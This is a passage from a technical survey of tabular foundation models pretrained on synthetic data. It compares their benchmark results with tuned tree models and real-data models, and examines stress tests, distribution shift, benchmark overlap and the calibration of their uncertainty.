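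Benchmark scores are the most direct evidence that transfer works, since the labels are real and nobody wrote the functions behind them. They are much weaker evidence of why it works, because each score reflects the combined effect of a prior, an architecture, a training budget and a set of choices about how to run the model.

### How TabArena and TALENT score a model

*TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark with a public leaderboard, which its maintainers update as new models appear. They picked its 51 datasets, 38 for classification and 13 for regression, from 1,053 candidates. The tables have between 748 and 150,000 rows. The benchmark splits each table into three parts, and a model predicts each part from the labelled rows of the other two. Repeating this three or ten times per dataset gives 816 splits in total. The error is one minus ROC AUC for two classes, log loss for more than two,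 and root mean squared error for numerical labels.

The leaderboard converts these errors into Elo ratings, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. A model with a 200-point lead over another wins about 76% of their comparisons. Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so TabArena also reports improvability, the average percentage by which a model's error would fall if the user switched to the best method on each dataset. If a model has an error of 0.10 and the best method has an error of 0.09, the model's improvability on that dataset is 10%.

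TALENT is larger, with 120 two-class datasets, 80 with more classes and 100 for regression. It uses one fixed split of each table, so the result on any single dataset is noisier.

TabArena tunes the conventional methods extensively but runs the synthetic-only models mostly with default settings. A "tuned" entry uses the best of 200 random settings on each dataset, and a "tuned and ensembled" entry takes a weighted average of the predictions from all of them.

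Six of TabArena's seven authors also work on models that compete on it. Five now contribute to TabPFN, and the sixth co-wrote both TabICLv2 and one of the newest leading models. This is no reason to reject the scores, since other teams can run the benchmark themselves, but the field has few evaluators who don't also build competing models.

### Margins over tuned trees

In February 2026, Qu and colleagues reported that TabICLv2, without tuning, substantially outperformed heavily tuned CatBoost and XGBoost on both benchmarks. CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM build gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. Prior Labs, which like Qu's team ran its own model, reported in May that TabPFN-3 won more than 80% of its TabArena comparisons with tuned and ensembled versions of all three programs.

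*TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), the September report on TabPFN-3's successor, has the easiest side-by-side comparison. RealMLP is a conventional neural network trained from scratch on each dataset, and TabDPT-Turbo is a newer version of TabDPT, which is pretrained on real tables. The benchmark fits each Elo column separately, so ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Pretraining data | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 15 largest | Elo, 13 regression | Improvability, all 51 |
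|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Synthetic | 1631 | 1788 | 1784 | 11.0% |
| TabICLv2 | Synthetic | 1565 | 1689 | 1672 | 11.8% |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | None | 1474 | 1608 | 1636 | 14.3% |
| TabDPT-Turbo | Real | 1434 | 1514 | 1594 | 15.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | None | 1404 | 1572 | 1472 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | None | 1394 | 1600 | 1479 | 16.1% |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | None | 1352 | 1534 | 1402 | 17.1% |

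TabPFN-3 leads the best tree entry by 227 points, which corresponds to winning about 79% of comparisons. TabICLv2 leads the same tree entry by 161 points, or about 72%. Both models' 95% intervals lie entirely above those of the three tree methods. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later model built on top of TabICLv2, gives almost the same ratings for both models from an October version of the leaderboard, so the result does not depend on one company's run.

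The gap is smaller when measured by error. By a rough conversion from the improvability scores, TabPFN-3's error is about 6% lower than that of tuned and ensembled LightGBM, which would raise a ROC AUC of 0.900 to about 0.906. This might matter a lot to a lender with millions of applicants, but someone with 500 rows could easily see a larger change from collecting another 100.

CatBoost is the best tree entry on the 15 largest datasets, which have between 10,000 and 100,000 training rows. TabICLv2 leads it by only 89 points and TabPFN-3 by 188, and with so few datasets the intervals overlap.

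For even larger tables, Prior Labs assembled 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million training rows and up to 200 columns. TabPFN-3 beat trees tuned for eight hours, and it also ranked first on 14 TALENT tables of similar length. But Prior Labs' own test mainly compared it with trees and TabICLv2. Jäger and colleagues later tested a different collection and found that tuned conventional neural networks did best on tables of this size, ahead of both TabPFN-3 and its successor.

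Which model is faster also depends on whether CatBoost has already been tuned. TabPFN-3 takes about 1.3 seconds per 1,000 training rows, while the full search for CatBoost takes more than 1,300 seconds. Once tuned, however, a single CatBoost model predicts 1,000 new rows in 0.04 seconds, about a tenth of the time TabPFN-3 takes.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 no longer lead TabArena. In mid-September, Jäger and colleagues ranked a version of TabPFN-3.5 first among 89 methods. On 19 October, the largest model from *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) was first. *Seldon TFM family* (Angebault, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 16 November a new checkpoint of LimiX-2 was first with about 1,998 points. Kumo Tabular was 27 points behind, and Seldon was fourth of 109 entries with 1,904.

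Kumo Tabular and Seldon learned only from synthetic tables. *LimiX-2* (2026) describes its model's pretraining data as exclusively synthetic too, although the leading checkpoint is newer than the paper. *TabFM* (2026) reports the same of Google's model, which led the default foundation models in the paper's own comparison. Several companies and universities have reached the top with different priors, so the success of synthetic pretraining doesn't depend on one group's unpublished recipe. Many of these groups, though, borrow from the TabICLv2 prior or architecture.

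The November leader is more than 430 Elo points above where TabICLv2 was in February, which means it would win over nine in ten comparisons between them. All three sizes of Kumo Tabular are more than 300 points above the strongest tuned trees and conventional networks. The smallest has 27 million parameters, about as many as TabICLv2, so at least part of the improvement comes from something other than network size.

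The order of the top few entries means much less. In the October snapshot, Kumo Tabular had 1,962 Elo points (95% interval 1,862 to 2,124) and LimiX-2 had 1,952 (1,866 to 2,082). Kumo Tabular won only 49% of its direct comparisons with LimiX-2. It ranked higher because Elo also counts results against all the other entries, including many that are no longer close to first place.

The leaderboard also doesn't show how much of the progress comes from better synthetic data. Cheng and colleagues found that changing the prior alone raised their model's regression rating by 228 points. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues also started from TabICLv2, but their new prior helped only marginally in short training runs. Their largest architectural gain came from letting the network alternate between comparing rows and comparing columns. They noticed that the prior mattered more in longer runs, and some of its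 features appear only in the second stage of training, so the two results may not conflict.

Choices made after training also affect benchmark scores. *FTFM* (2026) compares models twice, once using a single standardised copy of each table and once using the usual method of averaging predictions over several altered copies. It concludes that performance depends on the quality of this averaging. A good score may therefore partly reflect engineering that has little to do with the functions the model was trained on.

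Kumo Tabular's results show more clearly how training on short synthetic tables transfers to long real ones. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues trained the model in three stages, first on tables of 1,024 rows, then on tables of up to 10,240 and finally up to 60,000. They tested the largest version after each stage on real tables of many sizes. The first-stage model performed about as well as the finished one on tables of up to about 1,000 training rows, and the second-stage model did so up to about 10,000. Each did worse than the finished model on longer tables. Row count in pretraining evidently matters even for an architecture designed for longer contexts.

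The number of columns seems to matter less. None of Kumo Tabular's training tables had more than 100 columns, yet it ranks first on RamanBench, a collection of spectra with a median of 1,836 columns and 270 rows. All three sizes of Kumo Tabular beat RamanPFN, a model built specifically for such spectra. Neighbouring columns of a spectrum are strongly related, which may make these tables easier than tables with as many unrelated columns.

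### Forecasting real series

Oreshkin and colleagues tested SarSim0 on GIFT-Eval, a similar benchmark for forecasting. It has 97 tasks, each a combination of a dataset, a time step and a forecast length. The overall score is the geometric mean of the model's errors, each divided by the seasonal forecast's error on the same task. A model with half the seasonal forecast's error on one task and twice its error on another therefore averages 1 across the two.

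TempoPFN, a recurrent network from Moroshan and colleagues, was trained only on data from their mixture of synthetic generators. On GIFT-Eval, it outperformed the earlier synthetic-only models in their comparison and most of the models trained on real series.

In 2024, *Chronos* found that training only on KernelSynth data gave worse forecasts than training mostly on real series. At least part of the weakness was probably in KernelSynth rather than in synthetic data generally, because the same small architecture later did clearly better when trained on SarSim0 data. *Chronos-2* repeated the comparison with newer generators in 2025, and its synthetic-only version, Chronos-2-Synth, performed only slightly worse than the full model.

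Prior Labs reports results on another benchmark, fev-bench, which has 100 forecasting tasks. Its entry, TabPFN-TS-3, is a version of TabPFN-3 with further training on synthetic series, and treats each time step as a row of a table. The other four models in the table below also learned from real series. The skill score is the percentage reduction in error compared with the seasonal forecast. The last column gives the share of tasks that overlap with a model's training data.

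| Model | Skill, full distribution | Skill, single forecast | Win rate, full distribution | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.3% | 35.5% | 91.7% | 0% |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 43.1% | 30.6% | 73.6% | 0% |
| TiRex | 42.6% | 30.0% | 83.4% | 1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 42.2% | 30.2% | 78.6% | 10% |
| Toto-1.0 | 40.7% | 28.2% | 71.6% | 8% |

The synthetic-only model ranks second by skill but fourth of these five by win rate, because it loses to TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 more often than its average error would suggest. Presumably a few large gains make up for many small losses. Its listed runtime is 235 seconds, compared with less than two seconds for Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5.

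Jäger and colleagues later found that TabPFN-3.5 forecasts better on fev-bench than TabPFN-TS-3, even though it had no additional training on time series. A good general prior for tables can apparently make up for the lack of a specialised one. However, TabPFN-3.5 is also a larger and newer network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

### Design and optimisation problems

Optimisation is a severe test of training on Gaussian-process draws, because real objectives may be nothing like smooth random surfaces. Nguyen and colleagues tested ExPT on four tasks from the Design-Bench collection. In two, the goal is to choose a body shape that lets a simulated robot move well, and in the other two it is to find DNA sequences that bind strongly to a particular protein.

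In each task, the model received labels for only 1% of the available designs, either a random sample or the worst-scoring ones, and had to propose better designs. ExPT had the best average result in both settings. Its result with the worst-scoring designs is more impressive because a model can't succeed there by copying the best examples it has seen.

ExPT shows a weaker form of transfer than applying one frozen model to any table. The functions in its pretraining were synthetic, but the inputs were unlabelled designs from the real task, and each domain had its own pretraining run. Pretraining therefore gave the model information about which robot shapes or DNA sequences were plausible. A user with a new design problem would need a similar pool of designs and would have to train again.

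ZeroShotOpt, from Meindl and colleagues, is closer to a general-purpose tool. It was trained on records of several Bayesian optimisation methods searching millions of Gaussian-process functions. Bayesian optimisation fits a model to the points tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. On benchmarks outside its training data, ZeroShotOpt needed about as many evaluations as leading optimisers to find good values, and sometimes fewer.

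This is good evidence that a search strategy can transfer but, like ExPT's tests on other kernels, it provides little evidence about whether the model predicts real objectives accurately. Standard optimisation benchmarks also include many functions with simple formulas. These functions are new to the model but may be easier than a laboratory experiment with noisy measurements and failed trials.

### What real data still adds

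Real-TabPFN provides the most direct comparison for tables. It started from the weights of the finished 2025 version of TabPFN and continued pretraining on a curated set of real tables, which improved its predictions. Both models share the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the gain. The real tables may have supplied patterns that the synthetic prior left out.

Some of the gain might have come from additional training of any kind, though, because Peroni and colleagues improved the same version of TabPFN with extra synthetic datasets alone. The two studies used different test sets, so their gains can't be compared directly. Peroni and colleagues' result also shows that a model can benefit from real data without training on the real rows, if developers use those rows to identify what the prior is missing.

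Models with better synthetic training have since outperformed the real-data models on average. When Qu and colleagues tested TabICLv2, the strongest entry on TabArena and TALENT was RealTabPFN-2.5, a later model of the same kind. TabICLv2 without tuning outperformed the tuned and ensembled RealTabPFN-2.5 on both benchmarks, and its win rate on TALENT was significantly above 50%. Its advantage was clearest on tables with more than 20,000 rows. Prior Labs later found that TabPFN-3 with default settings led the tuned and ensembled RealTabPFN-2.5 by 72 Elo points on TabArena, which corresponds to a win rate of about 60%.

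RealTabPFN-2.5 kept an advantage in two settings. One was prediction from only 16 labelled rows, where it did better than TabICLv2. Training on real data may be particularly useful here, because with so few labels the predictions depend heavily on the model's prior assumptions. But TabICLv2 had never been trained on contexts this small, so the result could also reflect a gap in its synthetic training that would be easy to fix.

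The other exception is a set of six biomedical datasets with more than 1,000 columns each and only a few hundred rows. When both models averaged predictions over the same number of passes, RealTabPFN-2.5 was slightly better than TabPFN-3. Prior Labs suspects the main reasons are technical, because RealTabPFN-2.5 processes up to 500 columns per pass while TabPFN-3 processes 200. With 32 passes, TabPFN-3 had the best score.

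TabDPT-Turbo, which is pretrained on real tables, scores slightly higher than tuned trees on TabArena but 131 points lower than TabICLv2 and 197 lower than TabPFN-3. Pretraining on real tables can work, but it has not beaten the best synthetic priors. One likely reason is that the real tables used for pretraining lack variety, which also seemed to limit Türkmen and colleagues' small network when it was trained on real tables.

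FTFM trains on synthetic and real data in different stages. It ranks among the top three of 72 methods on TabArena's classification datasets, which shows that a mixed approach is competitive. Its architecture and averaging method also differ from those of its rivals, so we can't tell from the ranking how much the real data contributed. Measuring that would require retraining FTFM for the same number of steps, with more synthetic data replacing the real data.

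The case for training on real data is stronger for forecasting. Chronos-2 beats TabPFN-TS-3 by about four points of skill. It also slightly outperforms Chronos-2-Synth, which is a much closer match to it than TabPFN-TS-3. Real series may be easier to use than real tables because a column of past values means much the same thing in every dataset, and one long series provides many training windows.

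### Overlap between pretraining and test data

A model trained on real data may already have been trained on part of the benchmark. If its training included the test rows, it could recall their labels. Even if it included only the training rows of the same table, the model could have learned how those particular columns relate to the label, an advantage it wouldn't have on a user's new table. Angebault and colleagues mention the need to keep real training tables separate from benchmarks as one of the drawbacks of using real tables. This is difficult with public datasets because the same table often appears on several sites under different names or with some columns removed.

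According to fev-bench, the training data of TimesFM-2.5 overlaps with 10% of the benchmark's tasks. If this overlap raised the model's skill score by ten points on those tasks, and the benchmark counted them normally, its average would rise by about one point. That is roughly the gap between TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS-3, so a modest amount of overlap could change the order of closely matched models. Overlap can't explain the lead of Chronos-2, which has none listed.

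Overlap between training and benchmark data can only favor models trained on real data, so when a synthetic-only model loses to one of them, some of the difference may come from memorization. Overlap cannot explain why TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 beat RealTabPFN-2.5. If anything, it made their wins look smaller.

Synthetic-only models can still benefit from a benchmark indirectly, through their developers' choices. Prior Labs excluded 26 TALENT datasets that earlier teams had used while developing TabPFN or TabICLv2, leaving 274. RamanPFN's developers worked with an older version of RamanBench that included 52 of the current 61 datasets, yet Kumo Tabular still beat RamanPFN. Kumo Tabular's developers kept a change to how the model handles categories because it helped on other datasets, even though it slightly lowered their TabArena score. These examples suggest that tuning to the benchmark is not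 the main reason for the recent gains, but the pressure to tune is growing, with a new leader every month or so.

### What the averages leave out

A model that leads on average can still be the wrong choice for a particular table. On TALENT, the largest Kumo Tabular model did better than LimiX-2 on 132 datasets and worse on 95. A model with an 80% win rate against tuned trees still loses to them in one comparison out of five. The leaderboard doesn't show users which group their own table belongs to, so it makes sense to compare the model with a tree model on some held-out labelled rows.

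Which model ranks best can also depend on the average used. In the September results, TabPFN-3.5 had an Elo of 1,866, compared with 1,823 for TabFM+, an extended version of TabFM. But TabFM+ had the lower improvability, at 5.8% compared with 7.0%, and was the best method on about eight datasets, compared with three for TabPFN-3.5.

Jäger and colleagues traced most of the improvability gap to two datasets, one on detecting contaminants in hazelnut spread and one on company bankruptcies in Poland. Both models have a ROC AUC above 0.997 on each dataset. A rise from 0.9985 to 0.9990 removes a third of the remaining error, so it counts as a major gain in improvability even though few users would notice it. The average gap of 1.2 percentage points adds up to about 61 points over 51 datasets, and a difference of 30 points on each of these two would account for nearly all of it.

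Rankings can also obscure how small the average difference between models is. On ScoringBench, which tests predicted distributions for numerical labels, Kumo Tabular beats LimiX-2 on 68 of 101 datasets and has a much better average rank, but the two models' errors are within 1% of each other on 59 datasets. TabArena's scores can understate failures. If a model runs out of memory on a dataset, TabArena gives it the score of an untuned random forest, whereas a user would get no prediction.

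The choice of tables may matter more than how the scores are averaged. *Beyond IID* (2026) argues that the standard benchmarks mostly cover tasks "where tabular foundation models already excel". These benchmarks tend to use tidy tables with a well-defined label, and usually split the rows into training and test sets at random. Most priors split their synthetic tables the same way, so the benchmarks share an assumption that would not hold for a bank predicting next year's defaults.

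The paper's own benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 datasets with up to a million training rows. The split is still random in 103 of them, but in 21 the model must predict later rows from earlier ones, and in 18 it must predict for a group it has not seen, such as a new hospital. A synthetic-only model, Kumo Tabular, led here as well in October, with 1,426 points, 50 ahead of TabPFN-3.5. However, its lowest ranks were on the unseen groups and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. Because nearly three-quarters of the datasets use random splits, a model can lead this leaderboard too without being the best choice for a new hospital.

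## Tests that look for where the models break

A benchmark average can hide a specific weakness because its datasets differ in many ways at once. A stress test changes one property of the data, such as the shape of the function or the number of rows, until the predictions fail. They may fail because the prior never produced such data, because the architecture cannot compute the right answer from the context, or because the context doesn't contain the answer. A wider prior can fix only the first kind of failure.

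### Tiny datasets with one or two inputs

In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) gave the first version of TabPFN very small datasets and plotted its predictions. The simplest had one input and two labelled points, a red one at −1 and a green one at +1. Many classifiers would make green steadily more likely from left to right. TabPFN instead became less certain outside the two points, and its curve had a small wiggle between them. The growing uncertainty is reasonable, since TabPFN's prior contains many functions that change direction, so two points give little information about distant inputs. The wiggle looks like an artefact, and it mostly disappeared when McCarter averaged several passes with shuffled columns and classes, as TabPFN's users normally do.

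Copying both points up to 64 times had no visible effect, although 64 consistent labels are better evidence than one. The coin experiment showed the same inability to count identical examples, so the cause is the architecture. Copying only the red point made red more likely on the left, as it should, but strangely also made green more likely on the right. Bayesian reasoning about noise doesn't explain both results. If repeated identical labels suggest that there is little noise, and so make the lone green label more credible, then copying both points should also have raised confidence.

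The 2025 version of TabPFN adds a fingerprint to each row so that the network can tell duplicates apart. Although this version is larger and has a broader prior, the curves had become bumpy when McCarter repeated the plots, and its behaviour on one and two inputs was "surprisingly worse".

In another test, the labels alternated along the line in a regular pattern. The first TabPFN did not fill in the pattern or continue it, and its predictions moved closer to 0.5 as McCarter added more cycles. An exact predictor whose prior included periodic functions would have become more confident. The prior is the most likely cause of this failure, because networks trained on time-series generators with seasonal patterns forecast seasonal series well.

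The 2025 version did much better on parity, a function that looks far harder. The parity of a row of zeros and ones is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. Changing any single input flips the label, so the nearest neighbours of a query row all have the opposite label, and averaging over them gives the wrong answer. With ten inputs there are 1,024 possible rows. Given 127 of them, the model predicted the parity of a held-out row with more than 99% accuracy after averaging over several passes. It must have learned a rule that applies to the whole table, so a general lack of ability is a less likely explanation for its odd behaviour with two points.

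### A smooth bowl in ten dimensions

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with Gaussian processes on standard test functions. Each Gaussian process was fitted to the context with one default kernel. The three functions below each have ten inputs and very little noise. Errors are root mean squared errors divided by the standard deviation of the labels, so always predicting the average would score 1.

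| Function | TabPFN-2.5, 100 rows | Gaussian process, 100 rows | TabPFN-2.5, 400 rows | Gaussian process, 400 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 0.512 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.007 |
| Dixon-Price | 0.427 | 0.442 | 0.162 | 0.279 |
| Rosenbrock | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.105 | 0.337 |

On its usual range and with ten inputs, the Griewank function is almost exactly a sum of ten squares, so a smooth kernel suits it very well. The many small ripples that give it a reputation for difficulty are tiny compared with the bowl beneath them. With 100 rows, TabPFN-2.5 made broadly similar errors on all three functions, as one would expect from a model with a very broad prior. The Gaussian process did very well on Griewank, the only function that matched its kernel, and improved only slowly on the other two. Changing its kernel considerably improved its results on those two.

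The theory described earlier suggests that the Griewank gap is too large to be explained by the breadth of TabPFN's prior alone. Judging by the widths of the two models' prediction intervals, TabPFN-2.5 lost nearly 3 nats more per row than the Gaussian process at both context sizes, or roughly 800 nats over the 300 rows between them. If the prior gave such Gaussian processes a millionth of its weight, an exact posterior would lose at most 14 nats more than the Gaussian process in total. So either TabPFN's prior almost never produces such functions, or the network has not learned to recognise them. Training the same network with more smooth functions in the prior would distinguish the two explanations.

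More rows help TabPFN-2.5, but Johnson and colleagues found that a small error tends to remain when the labels are almost free of noise. They consider the model less suitable for replacing a precise computer simulation. The noise in most real tables would hide an error that small.

### Relevant rows lost in a long context

The first TabPFN worked best on small tables. The 2024 paper that introduced LoCalPFN reported that TabPFN scaled poorly to larger and more complex datasets. To address this, LoCalPFN gives the network only the nearest neighbours of each query row as context and fine-tunes it on the user's data. Selecting nearby rows fits Nagler's theorem that a predictor's bias can vanish only if it ignores distant rows.

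McCarter saw a similar pattern on images of handwritten digits, with each pixel as a column. The first TabPFN was competitive with other methods when it had few labelled images, but came last with 300 or 1,000. The 2025 version ranked in the middle. Having too many columns cannot be the whole problem, because the first TabPFN nearly matched logistic regression and clearly beat XGBoost on a cancer dataset with 57 tissue samples and 22,283 gene measurements per sample, more than 200 times the number of columns it was intended for. Linear models tend to be sufficient for that kind of data, but logistic regression, which is also linear, struggled on the images too.

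Long contexts cause trouble partly because of how attention weights are calculated. Each context row receives a score, and its weight is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the rows' scores. Suppose one relevant row has a score of 8 and every other row has a score of 0. With 1,000 other rows, the relevant row gets 75% of the weight. With 15,000, it gets only 17%, even though its score is still 8. Researchers call this attention fading.

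While developing TabICLv2, Qu and colleagues built a test whose training data had four clusters of "negative" rows and a fifth cluster with a single labelled row, the anchor. The 20 query rows all lay close to the anchor, so the correct answer depended on that one row. They then increased the number of negatives to 15,000, although the networks had trained only on tables of 1,024 rows.

With standard attention, accuracy fell as the negatives accumulated, and at 15,000 the region assigned to the anchor's class collapsed. A known correction multiplies the scores by a learned constant times the logarithm of the number of rows. In the example above, scaling the score of 8 in proportion to that logarithm would raise it to 11.1 at 15,000 rows, giving the relevant row 82% of the weight. This correction helped but failed at extreme sizes. TabICLv2's version, which also adjusts the scaling to each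 query row, kept accuracy at 100% throughout.

All three networks were trained on the same kind of synthetic tables, so this failure comes from the architecture, and fixing it does not require a wider prior. The test has only two dimensions and well-separated clusters, but the result seems to hold on real data. A random-forest add-on for larger tables improved the first TabICL but did not help TabICLv2.

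### Missing values and wrong labels

When Moroshan and colleagues tested TempoPFN on series with missing values, its median error rose by only about 4%. But a median can hide large errors on a minority of series, such as those where the gap covers the only seasonal peak in the context. A model then lacks the information it needs to predict the next peak, and the best it can do is widen its forecast range.

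TabICLv2 could gain more from a wider prior here, because its pretraining tables have no missing values. Qu and colleagues suggest adding missing values to pretraining, or columns that mark where values were missing, but they haven't tried either.

They also added wrong labels to real tables and found that TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5 were quite robust compared with tree-based models. This makes sense, because a network trained on millions of noisy tables has learned not to fit every label. Without careful tuning, boosted trees start to fit the wrong labels along with the correct ones.

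Random label errors, however, are easier to handle than systematic ones. If a fifth of the labels in a two-class table flip at random, a true probability p becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. The flips preserve the order of the probabilities, so a model that averages well can still rank the rows correctly. If a hospital instead records the wrong diagnosis for most of its older patients, the labels consistently fit the wrong rule, and no prior would let a model detect this from the table alone.

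### Query rows unlike the context rows

Most priors split each table into context and query rows at random, so a network lowers its pretraining loss by treating the context as a fair sample of the population that the query rows come from. This training does not prepare it for future data that differ from past data.

Suppose a lender's default rate was 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% in four successive years, with the same number of loans each year. If the table has no date column, the best prediction for the fifth year under such a prior is the average, 5%. A person looking at the yearly figures would expect about 10%. Adding a date column helps, but the prediction then depends on which functions the prior gives the most weight to beyond the last date. A tree would stay at 8%, while a straight line would reach 10%.

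If only the inputs change and the rule for the labels stays the same, the exact posterior remains valid, although it may be very uncertain about inputs far from those in the context. If the rule changes after the last labelled row, the context contains no evidence of the change.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* tested nine models on three tables whose query rows came from a different group than the context rows. ROC AUC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower than on query rows from the same group as the context. The loss was largest when the models predicted high blood lead in children and the two groups differed in household poverty. It was smallest when they predicted voter turnout in the southern United States using context rows from the rest of the country. TabPFN-3's prior includes tables with changing mechanisms, but it lost accuracy on the blood-lead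 table, as did the other eight models.

These gaps are modest and hard to interpret. Some groups may be harder to predict than others, which could be checked by giving the models labelled rows from the new group. The third table, on home-equity loans, had only 278 unshifted test rows, so its ROC AUC has a standard error of at least 0.03, as large as many of the gaps. Its two groups differ mainly in how many borrowers repay, and ROC AUC is a poor measure of how well a model handles that difference. If 10% of the context rows but half of the query rows are positive, and the groups are otherwise alike, a prediction of 10% should become 50%. Correcting the predictions in this way would not change the ranking of the rows, so ROC AUC would be the same with or without the error.

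The paper also concludes that pretraining on real data does not make models more robust. Its comparison can't support that conclusion, because it counts the TabPFN models as trained on real data when several of them were trained only on synthetic tables.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN-2.5 on 14 shifts. Seven used ordinary tabular data. In the other seven, the columns were features that a separate network had extracted from images or text. The table below gives the accuracy on each of the first seven, and its last column is for Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a model with a prior designed for change over time.

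| Task | Context rows | Shifted query rows | No shift | Shifted | Shifted, Drift-Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest type | 2,000–2,500 m elevation | Above 3,000 m | 90.4% | 6.9% | 10.6% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland | Hungary | 82.4% | 66.8% | 65.6% |
| Bank marketing | May–August 2008 | October–November 2008 | 90.2% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Income (recent survey) | One US state | Another state | 79.9% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
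| Credit default | University education | Graduate school | 84.7% | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| Hospital readmission | Emergency admissions | Planned admissions | 88.6% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Income (1994 census) | Men | Women | 82.0% | 91.4% | 91.2% |

The forest result is worse than guessing among the seven types. The model fails because the context has few or no labelled examples of the trees that dominate above 3,000 m, which are rare or absent at the lower elevations. A few labelled rows from high elevations would probably help more than any change to the model. The drop on the heart-disease table is more typical of what users might see, since hospitals differ in both their patients and their measurements.

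On the other five tables, accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points or rose. Accuracy can rise without the model having learned more about the new group. For example, fewer women than men in the 1994 census had high incomes, so predicting a low income was more often correct for women. The researchers explain such cases by proving that, if the rule for the labels stays the same, a shift changes accuracy only to the extent that it makes the rows the model gets wrong more or less common. Suppose a model is always right on easy rows and right half of the time on hard ones. If 20% of the rows are hard, its accuracy is 90%. A shift that changes a fifth of the rows could lower accuracy to 80% by raising the share of hard rows to 40%, or raise it to 100% by removing them all.

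### Priors with drift built in

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues introduced Drift-Resilient TabPFN in 2024. The parameters of the causal graphs in its prior change over time, so the network can learn to account for a drifting rule. On the shifts in the table, it performed almost the same as standard TabPFN, apart from a small gain on the forest data. It did worse on most of the image tasks. When the context contained photographs and the query rows came from paintings, cartoons and sketches, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 72% for standard TabPFN. Across all the harmful shifts, its accuracy was 2.2 points lower on average.

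In this test, including one kind of shift in the prior does not appear to protect against other kinds. The test is a weaker one of the model's intended use, because only the bank-marketing data involve time, and they span the collapse of Lehman Brothers, when interest rates and consumer confidence changed abruptly instead of drifting. The comparison also mixes the effect of the prior with that of an older network. Drift-Resilient TabPFN was already less accurate on unshifted forest data, at 77.7% compared with 90.4%.

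There is also no clear evidence yet for a broader set of shifts such as O'PRIOR's, because that study's benchmarks barely tested them. To show that a drifting prior works, researchers would need to train one current architecture with and without drift, then test both versions on tables that change gradually.

Drift can also cause problems for methods that shorten a long context by choosing which rows to show the model. *TabDivER* (2026) tests such methods on a benchmark of industrial tables whose training rows all predate the test rows. Choosing the rows most similar to the query often selects outdated ones, whose labels follow an earlier relationship with the features. Adding more varied rows helped the 2025 version of TabPFN, which has a small context window, but it can harm models that already select rows well on their own. Users with changing data may therefore need to favour recent rows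 over similar ones, even if nearest neighbours work best on a static table.

### Does uncertainty rise on unfamiliar data?

A wrong prediction does less damage when the model assigns it high uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues' results for numerical labels are encouraging. If errors are roughly normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval should be about 3.9 times as wide as the root mean squared error. The table compares this width with the average width of TabPFN-2.5's intervals, again for ten inputs and little noise.

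| Function | Rows | Error | Width that fits the error | Actual width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 100 | 0.512 | 2.01 | 2.27 |
| Griewank | 400 | 0.100 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Rosenbrock | 400 | 0.105 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Ackley | 400 | 0.210 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

TabPFN-2.5's intervals were about as wide as they should have been even on Griewank with 100 rows, where its error was almost 50 times that of the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process's intervals were sometimes far too narrow when its assumptions failed. On a buckling problem with categorical inputs and only 40 rows, its typical error was 0.17 but its intervals were only 0.04 wide. TabPFN-2.5 had a larger error on that problem, 0.42, but its intervals were 0.66 wide and contained almost all of the true values.

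A prior that varies the amount of noise may explain this. A network trained on it can treat any structure it fails to recognise as noise and widen its intervals, as in the earlier example of fitting a straight line to x². A user therefore cannot tell from a wide interval whether the data are noisy or the function is unfamiliar.

The evidence for classification is more mixed. On the shifted forest data, TabPFN-2.5 was clearly uncertain but still overconfident. Its predictions had an average entropy of 1.48 nats, not far below the 1.95 nats of an even spread over seven classes. That average implies that the favoured class had a mean probability of at least 23%, but the model was right only 7% of the time.

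Class imbalance can also distort the probabilities. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) found TabPFN well calibrated when the classes in the context were balanced, but increasingly biased towards the majority class as the imbalance grew. Because the bias goes in one direction, moving the decision threshold can correct for it. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that TabPFN stays better calibrated than XGBoost when data change over time, but a comparison with one competitor doesn't establish that the probabilities are accurate.

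Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tested whether the model's confidence could at least be used to detect harmful shifts. They averaged the probability of the predicted class over batches of 128 unlabelled rows and set a threshold that 5% of unshifted batches would cross. Seven shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points. On each of six of them, at least 96% of batches crossed the threshold. On the seventh, heart disease, 74% did.

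The alarm also went off often on the other seven shifts, which did little harm. It stayed silent, as it should have, for only 45% of batches on average, and never for the census or bank data. The researchers oriented the scores to separate shifted from unshifted batches, so an alarm may also reflect a rise in confidence. This seems likely for the census data, where accuracy rose too.

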